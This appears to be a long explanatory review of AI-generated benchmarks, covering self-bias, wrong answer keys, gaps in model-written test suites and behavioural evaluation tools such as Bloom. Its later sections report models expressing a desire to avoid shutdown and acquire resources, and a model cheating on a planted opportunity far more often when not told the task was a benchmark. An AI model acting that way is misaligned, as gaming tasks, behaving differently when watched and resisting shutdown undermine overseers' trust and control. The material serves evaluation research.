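The verifiability ratings are doubtful evidence about the answer keys. The human-written biology tasks received one of the lowest ratings, yet GPT-6 Astra reached the expected answer on 98% of them. One reason may be that the judges considered whether an answer could be checked from the supplied files alone, and some of those tasks require outside scientific resources.

Newer models' scores provide a better check on the answer keys. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after both generators, matched the key on 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks in both biology and materials science. Unless the two models make the same mistakes, at most a few of those keys can be wrong. The keys for Claude Opus 4.8's biology tasks are less certain, because GPT-6 Astra scored only 81% on them. But even if the key was wrong on every task GPT-6 Astra failed, the ten models would still average about 71% on the remaining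 tasks, compared with 80% on the human-written ones, so at least some of the added difficulty is real.

This check only works once a stronger model is available, so it can't help with tasks that every current model fails.

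## Does a model score better on its own test?

In several of the experiments so far, the generators also took the tests they had written, which may have given them an unfair advantage. A generator chooses the subjects and answers questions written in its own style. If it also wrote the answer key, it gets credit for repeating its own mistakes. *Self-bias* is the resulting gain in score or rank compared with an independent test. It can be large enough to change which model comes first, but some studies find almost none.

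### Measuring the advantage

A high score on its own test doesn't prove that a model is biased, because the model may be strong or the test easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, allow for both by comparing the model with a group of reference models:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

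Suppose a model scores 77% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%. On a human-written test, it scores 50% and they also average 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10.

The researchers had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write one test in mathematics and one in language understanding. All seven took every test and served as the reference models. The human-written tests were MATH and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 70%, those values correspond to about seven and four percentage points, respectively.

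The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline. Some models did relatively worse on most of the model-written tests than on the human-written one, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to contamination. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models for contamination in mathematics and four in language understanding. Contamination raises a model's baseline, which makes its self-bias look smaller and that of the other models look larger. But the check compares results on human-written and synthetic tests, so it may also flag a model that is really better at human-written questions. Both models flagged in mathematics were reasoning models, which might gain more from harder questions.

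Contamination can't explain the averages, though. When seven models are their own reference group, their relative scores on any single test average exactly 1, whether or not some of them have seen the questions. So the average of 0.103 depends only on how well the models scored on their own tests.

### How a wrong key rewards the generator

A generator that rounds down when it writes the key for the bus problem will probably round down again when it takes the test, and the grader will mark its answer of 2 as correct. Suppose 10% of a test's keys are wrong, and two models each answer 80% of the other questions correctly, which gives each of them 72 points out of 100. One of them wrote the test and repeats its own errors on 70% of the questions with wrong keys, which raises its score to 79. The other makes the same errors on only 20% of those questions and scores 74. Even a better model, one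 that answers 85% of the correctly keyed questions correctly and never matches a wrong key, would score only 76.5.

An error rate of 10% in the answer keys is realistic. OpenAI's o3-mini checked the keys of the generated mathematics tests and judged 12% of the answers wrong on average, ranging from 7% for the most accurate generator to 18% for the least accurate.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average, models match their own answer keys at least as often as they match one another's. Suppose model A answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and model B does so 60% of the time. If each writes a key and later answers afresh, A matches its own key 82% of the time and B matches its own 52% of the time, an average of 67%. Each matches the other's key 58% of the time. These figures are the same whether the right answer is yes or no. The theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage for every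 model, because an inconsistent generator like B can score lower with its own key than with another model's.

To find out how much wrong keys contribute, the researchers tested three possible causes of self-bias separately:

- **Wrong keys:** The model supplied keys for human-written questions.
- **Question domain:** The model wrote the questions, and o3-mini reworded them and supplied the keys.
- **Style:** The model reworded human-written questions, which kept their human keys.

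| Cause | Effect in mathematics | Share | Effect in language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

Each share is a fraction of the sum of the three effects, which exceeds the measured self-bias by a third in mathematics and by almost a fifth in language understanding. The effects must therefore overlap, or some of the estimates are too high. The wrong-key estimate may be too high because a generator probably finds human-written questions harder than its own, and so produces more wrong keys for them. The question-domain estimate depends on o3-mini, which was used in place of human annotators and surely made some mistakes. Still, the wrong-key effect is almost four times the next largest in mathematics and seven times in language understanding, so it is probably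 the main cause of the self-bias.

### Three models, three winners

Many tasks, such as translation, have no single correct answer, so a translation test needs a way of grading the results as well as texts to translate. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote a text graded all its translations from 1 to 6. The researchers then converted the grades into ranks, where 1 is best. The average ranks are all below 2 because many translations tied.

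| Translator | Rank when Gemini writes and grades | Rank when GPT-4.1 does | Rank when Claude does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. Only one of them can be the best translator overall, so a developer who relied on a single model's test would have had a good chance of picking the wrong one.

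Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as the difference between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two. Models generally ranked higher on their own tests, but Gemini did not on Kurdish texts. Claude gained the most, at 0.55 places. The measure exaggerates each model's own contribution, because it also reflects the bias of the other tests. When GPT-4.1's test favours GPT-4.1, Claude ranks lower on it, which raises Claude's measured self-bias.

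One possible cause is that models avoid writing texts they would translate badly, which the researchers call *translatability bias*. The researchers originally asked each model to write a text together with a reference translation. The graders never used that translation, so it could affect the scores only by changing which texts the models wrote. To test for this bias, the researchers also asked for texts without translations. They scored the translations with MetricX, a separate program that estimates translation errors, so lower scores are better.

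When Gemini also wrote a reference translation, the score improved from 8.49 to 2.73 in Bemba and from 12.9 to 7.54 in Aymara. GPT-4.1's scores improved by less than one point and Claude's by less than 0.2. The models seem to choose texts that are easier to translate when they have to translate them, though the effect is large only for Gemini. However, 22% of the texts Gemini wrote without a translation were broken, with the same words repeated over and over, and writing a translation too may have improved its score partly by preventing some of these failures.

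Avoiding hard texts also doesn't fully explain the self-bias, because an easier text can help every translator. In Bemba, asking for texts alone reduced Gemini's self-bias only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.52 places, and the other two models' self-bias increased.

A better explanation is that each model writes these languages in its own way. Even on different topics, a model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. The broken texts are an extreme case. In one, Gemini repeated an Aymara word dozens of times, then sensibly translated all the repetitions together as "various other activities". Gemini removed such repetition from its own texts somewhat more often than the other two translators did, but it still kept the repetition at least 80% of the time.

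### Writing the test and judging the answers

A model could have two advantages in the translation tests, since it both wrote the texts and graded the translations. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing by having MetricX grade translations of the model-written texts, and the effect of judging by having the models grade translations of human-written texts. The table shows how many places each model gained.

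| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Judges the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Does both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Judging produced more self-bias than writing for all three models, so a developer who can change only one role should probably replace the judge. The researchers conclude that the two biases compound, because doing both always produced more self-bias than writing alone, but only Claude's results clearly suggest this. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, doing both produced less self-bias than judging alone. The judging experiment used different texts, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

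Self-bias mostly disappeared when the models wrote the test texts in English. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, no model ranked itself more than 0.15 places higher than the others ranked it, and in four of six cases the model ranked itself slightly lower. The three models write varied English, so each model's texts have fewer peculiarities that only that model handles well.

A similar experiment with open-ended chatbot questions only partly supports this. Gemini gained 0.39 places on questions in Bemba and almost none on those in English. But GPT-4.1 gained about 0.2 places in Bemba, English and Korean, so fluency in a language doesn't always prevent self-bias.

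Translation between Chinese and English, which all three models do well, gives a less informative result. Each model still gave itself the highest average grade, but two of them gave every translator at least 5.98 out of 6. Grades this close to the maximum leave a biased judge little room to favour one translator over another.

### Studies that find little self-bias

The design experiment by Zheng and colleagues, described in the last section, found mostly modest differences between models' scores on questions from their own family and on those from other families. The widest comparison, with eight families, used computer science questions in English:

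| Model family | Own family's questions | Other families' questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 93.6% | 91.0% | +2.6 |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 87.0% | +1.8 |
| Doubao | 88.8% | 87.3% | +1.5 |
| Llama | 83.3% | 82.3% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 91.5% | 90.8% | +0.7 |
| Grok | 92.7% | 92.6% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 | 86.4% | 89.5% | −3.1 |
| Claude | 79.0% | 88.1% | −9.1 |

These differences aren't adjusted for how hard each family's questions were. The panel found the questions from Qwen3 and Claude hardest, which makes both families look worse on their own tests than they should. A rough correction, using the panel's average score on each generator's automatically graded questions, moves Qwen3 to about +1 and Claude to about −6, and leaves the other six families within about one point of zero. Claude's disadvantage is hard to explain, but it is based on only 243 answers from one model.

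A second study, *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), had a model write puzzles about flawed text, such as a paragraph with one sentence that doesn't belong. A second copy of the model checked each puzzle, and a third tried to solve it. If it succeeded, the first copy made the puzzle harder. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each produced 700 puzzles this way, and 12 models attempted all of them.

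The paper subtracts the average score of other families' models from the average score of the generator's own family. It reports differences of −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, 2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for Llama, and concludes that no family has an advantage. But applying the same definition to the paper's own table of scores gives about +13.9, −4.8, −9.1 and +4.3. Even these recalculated differences are poor measures of self-bias, because they mostly reflect which families include weak models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, averaged only 20% across the four sets.

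Comparing only the four generators avoids that problem. Each took all four tests, so differences in their ability and in the tests' difficulty cancel out in the average. On the finished puzzles, a generator scored on average 0.5 points lower on its own test than the other three generators did on that test. This result supports the paper's conclusion better than the paper's own index does.

The result is different for the first versions of the puzzles, before the writer made them harder in response to the solver's successes. On those versions, the generators scored an average of 1.6 points higher on their own test than the other three did. The difference is small and could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that the process may have hidden a slight self-bias instead of preventing it. Each generator's puzzles kept changing until a copy of that generator failed or the process stopped,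 which could have introduced an opposite skew that brought the index close to zero.

### Why the results differ

The source of the answer keys probably matters most. In the tests with the largest measured effect on scores, the generators supplied their own keys, and about one in eight was wrong. Zheng and colleagues used a separate model to look for wrong keys and dropped the questions it flagged. If wrong keys cause most self-bias, this check should have removed much of it, which fits the small gaps they found. A key from another model helps less when both models make the same mistakes.

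Some tests never ask the generator for an answer. In *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the test-takers are models that judge conversations. A program first chooses one of seven flaws, such as a self-contradiction, and the turn in which it should appear. The generator then writes two conversations about the same document, one of which contains the flaw. Because the program sets the answer key before the generator writes anything, the key can be wrong only if the generator fails to follow the instructions, for example by accidentally adding a second flaw. A separate verifier that knows the intended flaw checks for this.

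The scoring is also strict, giving a judge credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. With five turns, a random guess would succeed once in 70 attempts, so a judge that merely prefers the style of one conversation would rarely get credit. Even with the fixed key and strict scoring, the generator might find its own planted flaws easier to recognise.

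Looser scoring gives a model's preferences more influence, as the translation experiments showed. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits this influence in a test on American and Chinese public policy by drawing two graders at random from four models for each open-ended answer. This is much better than having one model grade everything, but the grading isn't independent, because all four models also take the test. On average, each grades half of its own answers and supplies half of the mark on those, so a quarter of its total mark comes from itself.

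In the same test, writing questions could even put a model at a disadvantage. Several models take turns writing the wrong options for the multiple-choice questions. Each sees the correct answer, falsely labeled as wrong, and has to suggest another. A model with a mistaken belief about the policy will probably suggest that belief as an option, and is then likely to choose it when taking the test. This may lower the model's score, whereas a mistake that ends up in the answer key raises it.

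Self-bias also depends on the generator's ability in the subject. A weak generator makes more mistakes in its answer keys, and in an unfamiliar language it uses odd phrasing that other models handle less well than it does. This is awkward for developers, who have the most reason to use model-written tests in languages and subjects with little existing material.

The same amount of self-bias is more likely to change a ranking when the models are close in ability. When Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude rank three weaker open models on Bemba, all three put Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 last. Neighbouring models were 0.47 to 0.94 places apart. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude were less than 0.2 places apart when ranked by one another on the four languages, so a self-bias of 0.26 to 0.55 places was enough to put each first on its own test.

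## What do model-written tests leave out?

Self-bias raises one model's score relative to the others, but a gap in a test can mislead about every test-taker. Suppose a task asks for a program that calculates how many buses a school needs, and a model writes the tests that decide whether a submitted program is correct. The tests could have three different gaps:

- They never try a bus with no seats, so they give no information about how a program handles impossible input. A whole topic is missing.
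- They only use numbers that divide evenly, such as 96 pupils and 48 seats. A program that wrongly rounds down still passes, because the tests cover division only in its easy form.
- They try 130 pupils and 48 seats but check only that the result is a whole number. A program that rounds down returns 2, and the tests can't detect the failure.

Ordinary question sets can have the same gaps, for example when a medical exam covers a disease only in its textbook form.

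### Why a high score gives no warning

A score is an average over the questions in the set, so a missing question can't lower it. Suppose a set covers 80% of the situations a developer cares about, and a model answers 95% of the questions correctly. Across all situations, the model's success rate could be as low as 76%, if it fails everything the set leaves out, or as high as 96%. An undetectable failure is worse than a missing question, because it counts as a success and raises the score.

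Item statistics don't reveal missing questions either. They can flag a wrong answer key when strong models fail the question, but a question that nobody wrote has no solve rate. Asking the generator to review its own tests may not help much. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an AI agent writing software can program a behaviour correctly but overlook the need to test it, and that its own tests won't reveal the gap.

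Omissions are also hard for other reviewers to spot. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted mistakes in lists of acceptable answers and had models review them. The models detected a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. After subtracting false alarms on sound lists, the detection rates were about 30% for wrong inclusions and 9% for omissions, so the true ratio may be closer to three, although the 9% is not clearly different from zero.

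### Counting the bugs that tests miss

Omissions are easiest to measure in programming, because researchers can run a test suite on programs they know to be wrong and count how many pass. For *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 problems from three programming competition sites, with an average of 37 wrong human submissions per problem. They measured how many of these submissions a test suite catches, and for how many problems it catches all of them.

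When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, many of the tests were invalid, and the suites often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs. The models' own programs passed these tests easily. The other common method, used in the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, generates random inputs and runs a correct program to get the outputs. This avoids wrong outputs, but the detection rate levelled off below 100% however many tests the researchers added, because many of the inputs exposed the same bugs.

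Test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed bugs written by humans much more often than bugs written by models. On a map of error patterns, the models' errors formed tight clusters, while the human errors were widely scattered. Ma and colleagues conclude that model-written tests focus on the kinds of mistakes models make. Some of the difference in spread may exist simply because many programmers wrote the human bugs.

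Model-written tests often miss models' bugs too, which matters more than missing human bugs when the tests are used to evaluate models. The researchers took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode's own tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

To improve the tests, Ma and colleagues built SAGA, which gives a model ten correct human-written programs for each problem, along with wrong submissions paired with the same person's corrected version. The model uses the correct programs to work out which boundary cases a good solution must handle, and it searches for inputs on which the wrong and corrected versions give different outputs. It then writes scripts that produce test inputs, and a correct program calculates the outputs. The table compares suites of 50 tests on 270 recent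 problems.

| How the tests were made | Wrong programs caught | Problems with all wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and outputs | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Software alters existing inputs | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, outputs from a correct program | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA with correct human programs only | 88.0% | 26.1% |
| SAGA with wrong and corrected pairs only | 88.2% | 26.7% |
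| SAGA with both | 90.6% | 32.6% |

Human knowledge cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 19% to 9%. The researchers seem to have drawn SAGA's wrong submissions from the same pool they used to score it, which would favour it. The version given only correct programs doesn't have this advantage, but it still clearly beat random inputs. Even the full system missed at least one wrong program on two-thirds of the problems.

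The omissions also affected how models ranked. On 101 problems shared with LiveCodeBench, replacing its tests with SAGA's lowered the models' average pass rate by about a tenth, and two Qwen models swapped places.

Tests that cover a case only in its easy form are particularly bad at catching slow programs, which give the right answer on small inputs but run out of time on large ones. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) showed models a faulty program and asked for one input that would make it fail. The best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded for 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that were too slow. Its overall success rate was 44%, compared with 93% for two human experts on a sample of 20 problems.

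### Reaching a bug without detecting it

A test can run the faulty part of a program and still pass it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. To detect the fault, the test also needs the right expected output. In the bus example, a test with 130 pupils triggers the rounding bug but doesn't detect it if the expected output is 2.

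Researchers had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, while those written in the same conversation as the faulty program detected only 14%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. The tests written from the description alone detected more faults even though they often triggered fewer, so their advantage probably came from better expected outputs.

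Writing more tests didn't solve the problem. With one prompting method that included the faulty program, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests, but those tests detected fewer faults than the ones it wrote from the description alone. The share of program lines that the tests ran didn't explain the differences in fault detection either. If a developer has a generator write a reference solution and then tests in the same session, the generator may therefore copy the solution's errors into the tests.

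Models seem to write tests that miss more bugs after seeing faulty code, whoever wrote that code. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that, on real software, tests written after seeing the faulty version detected 7.1% of bugs, compared with 13.5% for tests written after seeing the corrected version. They also found that models were less misled by their own code than by other code.

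Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that expected outputs are a weak spot. Without time to reason, models wrote test suites for short programming tasks that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. When the researchers replaced each wrong expected output with the result from a correct program, the usable suites still caught about 94% of wrong programs. So for short tasks, the models chose good inputs but miscalculated the outputs. Correct outputs weren't enough on Ma and colleagues' competition problems, so the choice of inputs probably matters more as problems get harder.

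### Do people leave out less?

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written and human-written tests on 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 of the bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught five.

But the model had a description of the bug and the change that fixed it. The people who wrote the other tests had written general ones, before the bug was known or without reference to it. Collections of real bugs also tend to contain bugs that existing tests missed, since developers usually fix the others before anyone records them. The result shows that a model can write a good test for a known bug, but it is very weak evidence about which bugs a model would test for unprompted. Vathana and colleagues say the advantage disappears without the bug's details, but they report detection rates only for bugs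 where the model had those details.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about relying on coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Across the study's 52 tasks, coverage was 88% for the model's tests and 85% for the human tests, despite the fourfold difference in bugs caught. A developer who checks only coverage could easily overlook failures that the tests don't detect.

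*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison and the best evidence that newer models leave out much less. The researchers gave five coding agents a problem from the competition site AtCoder and one correct human solution. The agents could run code while writing their tests but could not see the official tests or the programs they would be judging.

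On about 26,700 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the agents' suites caught 91.9% to 93.2% of the bugs, and the official suites caught 93.6%. This comparison favours the official suites, because a bug they had missed could not be in the sample. The researchers therefore also examined 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, and an agent running GPT-5.4 found 589 that were wrong. The researchers confirmed each one by comparing its output with the outputs of eight accepted human-written programs and checking that the problem's rules allowed the test input.

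On 19 newer problems, tests written by a model working as an agent missed 10% of the bugs, compared with 34% when the same model answered a single request. The agent had tools, a different prompt and the chance to revise its tests, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most. In a separate experiment, withholding the results of running code barely changed how many new bugs each extra test caught. The method also needs correct programs written by humans, which an AI-built set of new problems may lack.

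### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using a second model to write questions helps if it covers what the first one leaves out. In most subjects, researchers haven't directly measured how often models leave out the same things, but they have measured how often models give the same wrong answers. If two models misunderstand the same topic, both may also fail to write a good question about it.

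*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The 60% figure cited earlier is its average for 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Pairs from the same developer agreed slightly more, and so did pairs of more accurate models.

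Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.1%, so their chance agreement is 81.1%. If they agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (90 − 81.1)/(100 − 81.1), or 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

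Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. They found that better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are shared.

Newer studies also find shared errors, though their results differ on whether choosing another developer's model helps. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that models with shared ancestry gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 44% for unrelated models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

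Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and six of them had a wrong key or more than one right answer. But such near-unanimous cases are rare. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, removing suspect keys barely changed the models' average errors.

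### What a second generator adds

Suppose two generators each write a test suite that misses 20% of bugs. If m is the share each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both suites | Extra bugs caught by the second suite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 points |
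| 0.8 | 16.8% | 3.2 points |

Adding more generators helps only up to a limit. Ma and colleagues use a standard approximation for tests in a suite that can also be applied to generators. By this approximation, n generators with correlation ρ are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, five generators are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth only two. The limit could be tighter still if there are bugs that no model tests for. If these make up 10% of all bugs, adding generators cannot bring the share missed below 10%.

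Shared failures among model-written programs limit the benefit of combining them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 problems. If one program fails 8 of 40 tests and another fails 10, they should share two failures by chance (8 × 10/40), but the real programs shared far more than that. Having five programs vote on each output raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap may only reflect tests that are hard for every model. The cause of the overlap matters little to a developer, because a bug that is hard for every generator to find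 will still be missing from the combined test.

Xie and colleagues' five agents each identified between 514 and 597 wrong programs that AtCoder had accepted. Together they identified 906, so combining generators can help. If each agent's misses were independent of the others', these totals would imply that only about eight such programs remained undiscovered. But two of the agents ran on the same model, and all five may tend to miss the same programs, so the number could be much higher.

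## What happens when models write tests of behaviour?

Anyone can confirm that a program is wrong by running it on an input where it fails. Developers also want to know what a model tends to do, such as whether it flatters users or tries to gain resources it doesn't need. A question about a tendency has no correct answer in the same sense, and its answer key only records which response counts as the behaviour.

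### Temptation and disguise replace difficulty

A scenario that tests behaviour is hard if it elicits the behaviour from a model that usually avoids it. Its difficulty depends on how strongly it encourages the behaviour and how well it hides that it is a test. The question "Would you flatter a user to keep them happy?" neither encourages flattery nor hides that it is a test, and nearly any well-trained model will answer no. A harder scenario might involve a user who has just remortgaged their house to open a café, shares a weak business plan and asks only for help with the menu prices.

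The counterpart of the solve rate is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations in which the behaviour appears. Like an average score, it depends on the mix of scenarios. Here are two hypothetical models:

| | Model A flatters | Model B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious scenarios | 1% | 5% |
| Subtle scenarios | 30% | 10% |
| Set with 90% obvious scenarios | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Set with 50% obvious scenarios | 15.5% | 7.5% |

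If a generator writes mostly obvious scenarios, both models being compared look good, and the test ranks the wrong one first if subtle situations are common in real use. Making every scenario as tempting as possible can also mislead, because a contrived situation may produce behaviour that ordinary users would never see.

A small experiment shows how much it can matter to hide from a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

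Generators often start with mild scenarios. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used models to write situations in which two values conflict, but many first drafts were too neutral to push the tested models to extremes. The researchers therefore added versions in which the user has strong preconceptions. They also found that models produced harder scenarios when they reasoned before writing. In the selection formula, neutral first drafts mean that the generator proposes hard items at a low rate.

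### The first large collection

The practice goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez and colleagues used language models to produce 154 datasets. The simplest method was to ask a model for yes-or-no questions. In the most elaborate, models generated and filtered text over several rounds to produce sentences that test for gender bias. For multiple-choice questions about risks from advanced AI, a model wrote each question with its options, and a model was asked separately which option showed the behaviour.

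Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more than they did for comparable human-written sets. The tests also produced new results. Larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's preferred answer and expressed more desire to acquire resources. More training on human feedback made models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

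Label agreement shows that people recognise the behaviour in the marked answer, but not that the question would lead a model to choose that answer, that the set covers the behaviour well, or that a model's answer about itself matches what it would do. People will readily agree that "yes" is the power-seeking answer to "Would you like unlimited power?" Subtle scenarios leave more room for disagreement, so a filter that requires agreement may remove them first.

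Obvious questions could still reveal differences between the models of 2022, but newer models have had much more training in how to answer them.

### A re-examination in 2024

In 2024, researchers re-examined part of this collection, about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics such as seeking power or wealth. People had written roughly a third of the questions, and an early version of Claude had written the rest. Models showed the same behaviour at different rates on the two kinds of question, with an average difference of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The rates should have been about equal if both kinds measured the same tendencies. The largest gap was for Haiku, which gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

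That extreme case may partly reflect an error in the answer key. The researchers also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely reversed. If the 88% comes from a reversed key, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer 12% of the time, less often than on the human-written questions. Correcting that topic would lower Haiku's average gap only from 23 points to about 20, which is still a large difference.

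The choice of subject matter probably explains some of the gap. When a newer model wrote replacement questions, the gap shrank to two or three points, but only after the researchers told the model which subjects the human-written questions covered. They didn't use those instructions for their final set because the human-written questions also missed some subjects of interest.

The researchers also converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A simple classifier separated the human-written from the model-written questions about power-seeking with 99% accuracy, which fell to 70% after the researchers regenerated the set. Formatting may have helped the classifier, because the human-written questions had a consistent layout, while the model-written ones had varied headings and never ended with the usual "Answer:". The researchers found the two kinds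 hard to tell apart by reading and weren't sure that separability was a good measure.

To find questions that could produce only one response, the researchers told GPT-4o mini to answer in the most power-seeking way it could, then in the least, and did the same for the other topics. A question whose answer never changes can't distinguish between models, even if its label is correct. Many questions about self-awareness had this problem because the alternative answer required the model to claim human experiences, such as loving spicy food. But the question isn't always the cause. Some models refuse to act out the bad behaviour, and better prompts widened the range of scores by up to 35 points on some topics.

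The collection also contained more obvious errors. Some model-written options included hints such as "(CORRECT)", some items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. Yet when GPT-4o mini graded every question on a scale of 1 to 10, the model-written ones averaged 8.1, compared with 7.5 for the researchers' own examples from 2022 and 7.2 for the other human-written questions.

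This ranking is weak evidence that the model-written questions were better. The judge may have been biased towards model-written text, and it may have missed serious errors. Its instructions were to give a score of 3 to any question with a reversed answer key. If it had done so for two fully inverted topics out of 16 equally large ones, the other 14 would have had to average about 8.8 to produce the overall 8.1. The researchers' replacement set averaged 8.5, but only after they used the same judge to discard every question that scored below 7.

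### Bloom and Petri

Newer tools have replaced most of these one-line questions with whole conversations. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that tests for one chosen behaviour in four steps:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and works out what to look for.
2. It writes detailed scenarios, including the user, the setting and the test-taker's instructions.
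3. A model plays the user and any software tools, adapting to the test-taker's responses as it tries to bring out the behaviour.
4. A judge model scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is usually the share of conversations that score at least 7.

In Bloom, the generator writes part of the test while the test-taker is taking it. A mild scenario can become tempting if the model playing the user is persistent, and a good scenario can fail to elicit the behaviour if that model stops pressing early.

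To check whether Bloom's scores were valid, the researchers instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, such as becoming increasingly enthusiastic, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong tendencies, though a behaviour a model has been told to show is probably easier to bring out than one it usually avoids. In a separate check on 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

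Bloom also lets the developer control how varied the scenarios are. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct ideas with four variations on each. When the researchers repeated scenarios, those that nearly always or almost never produced the behaviour gave stable results, while those in between could produce it in one run and not in another.

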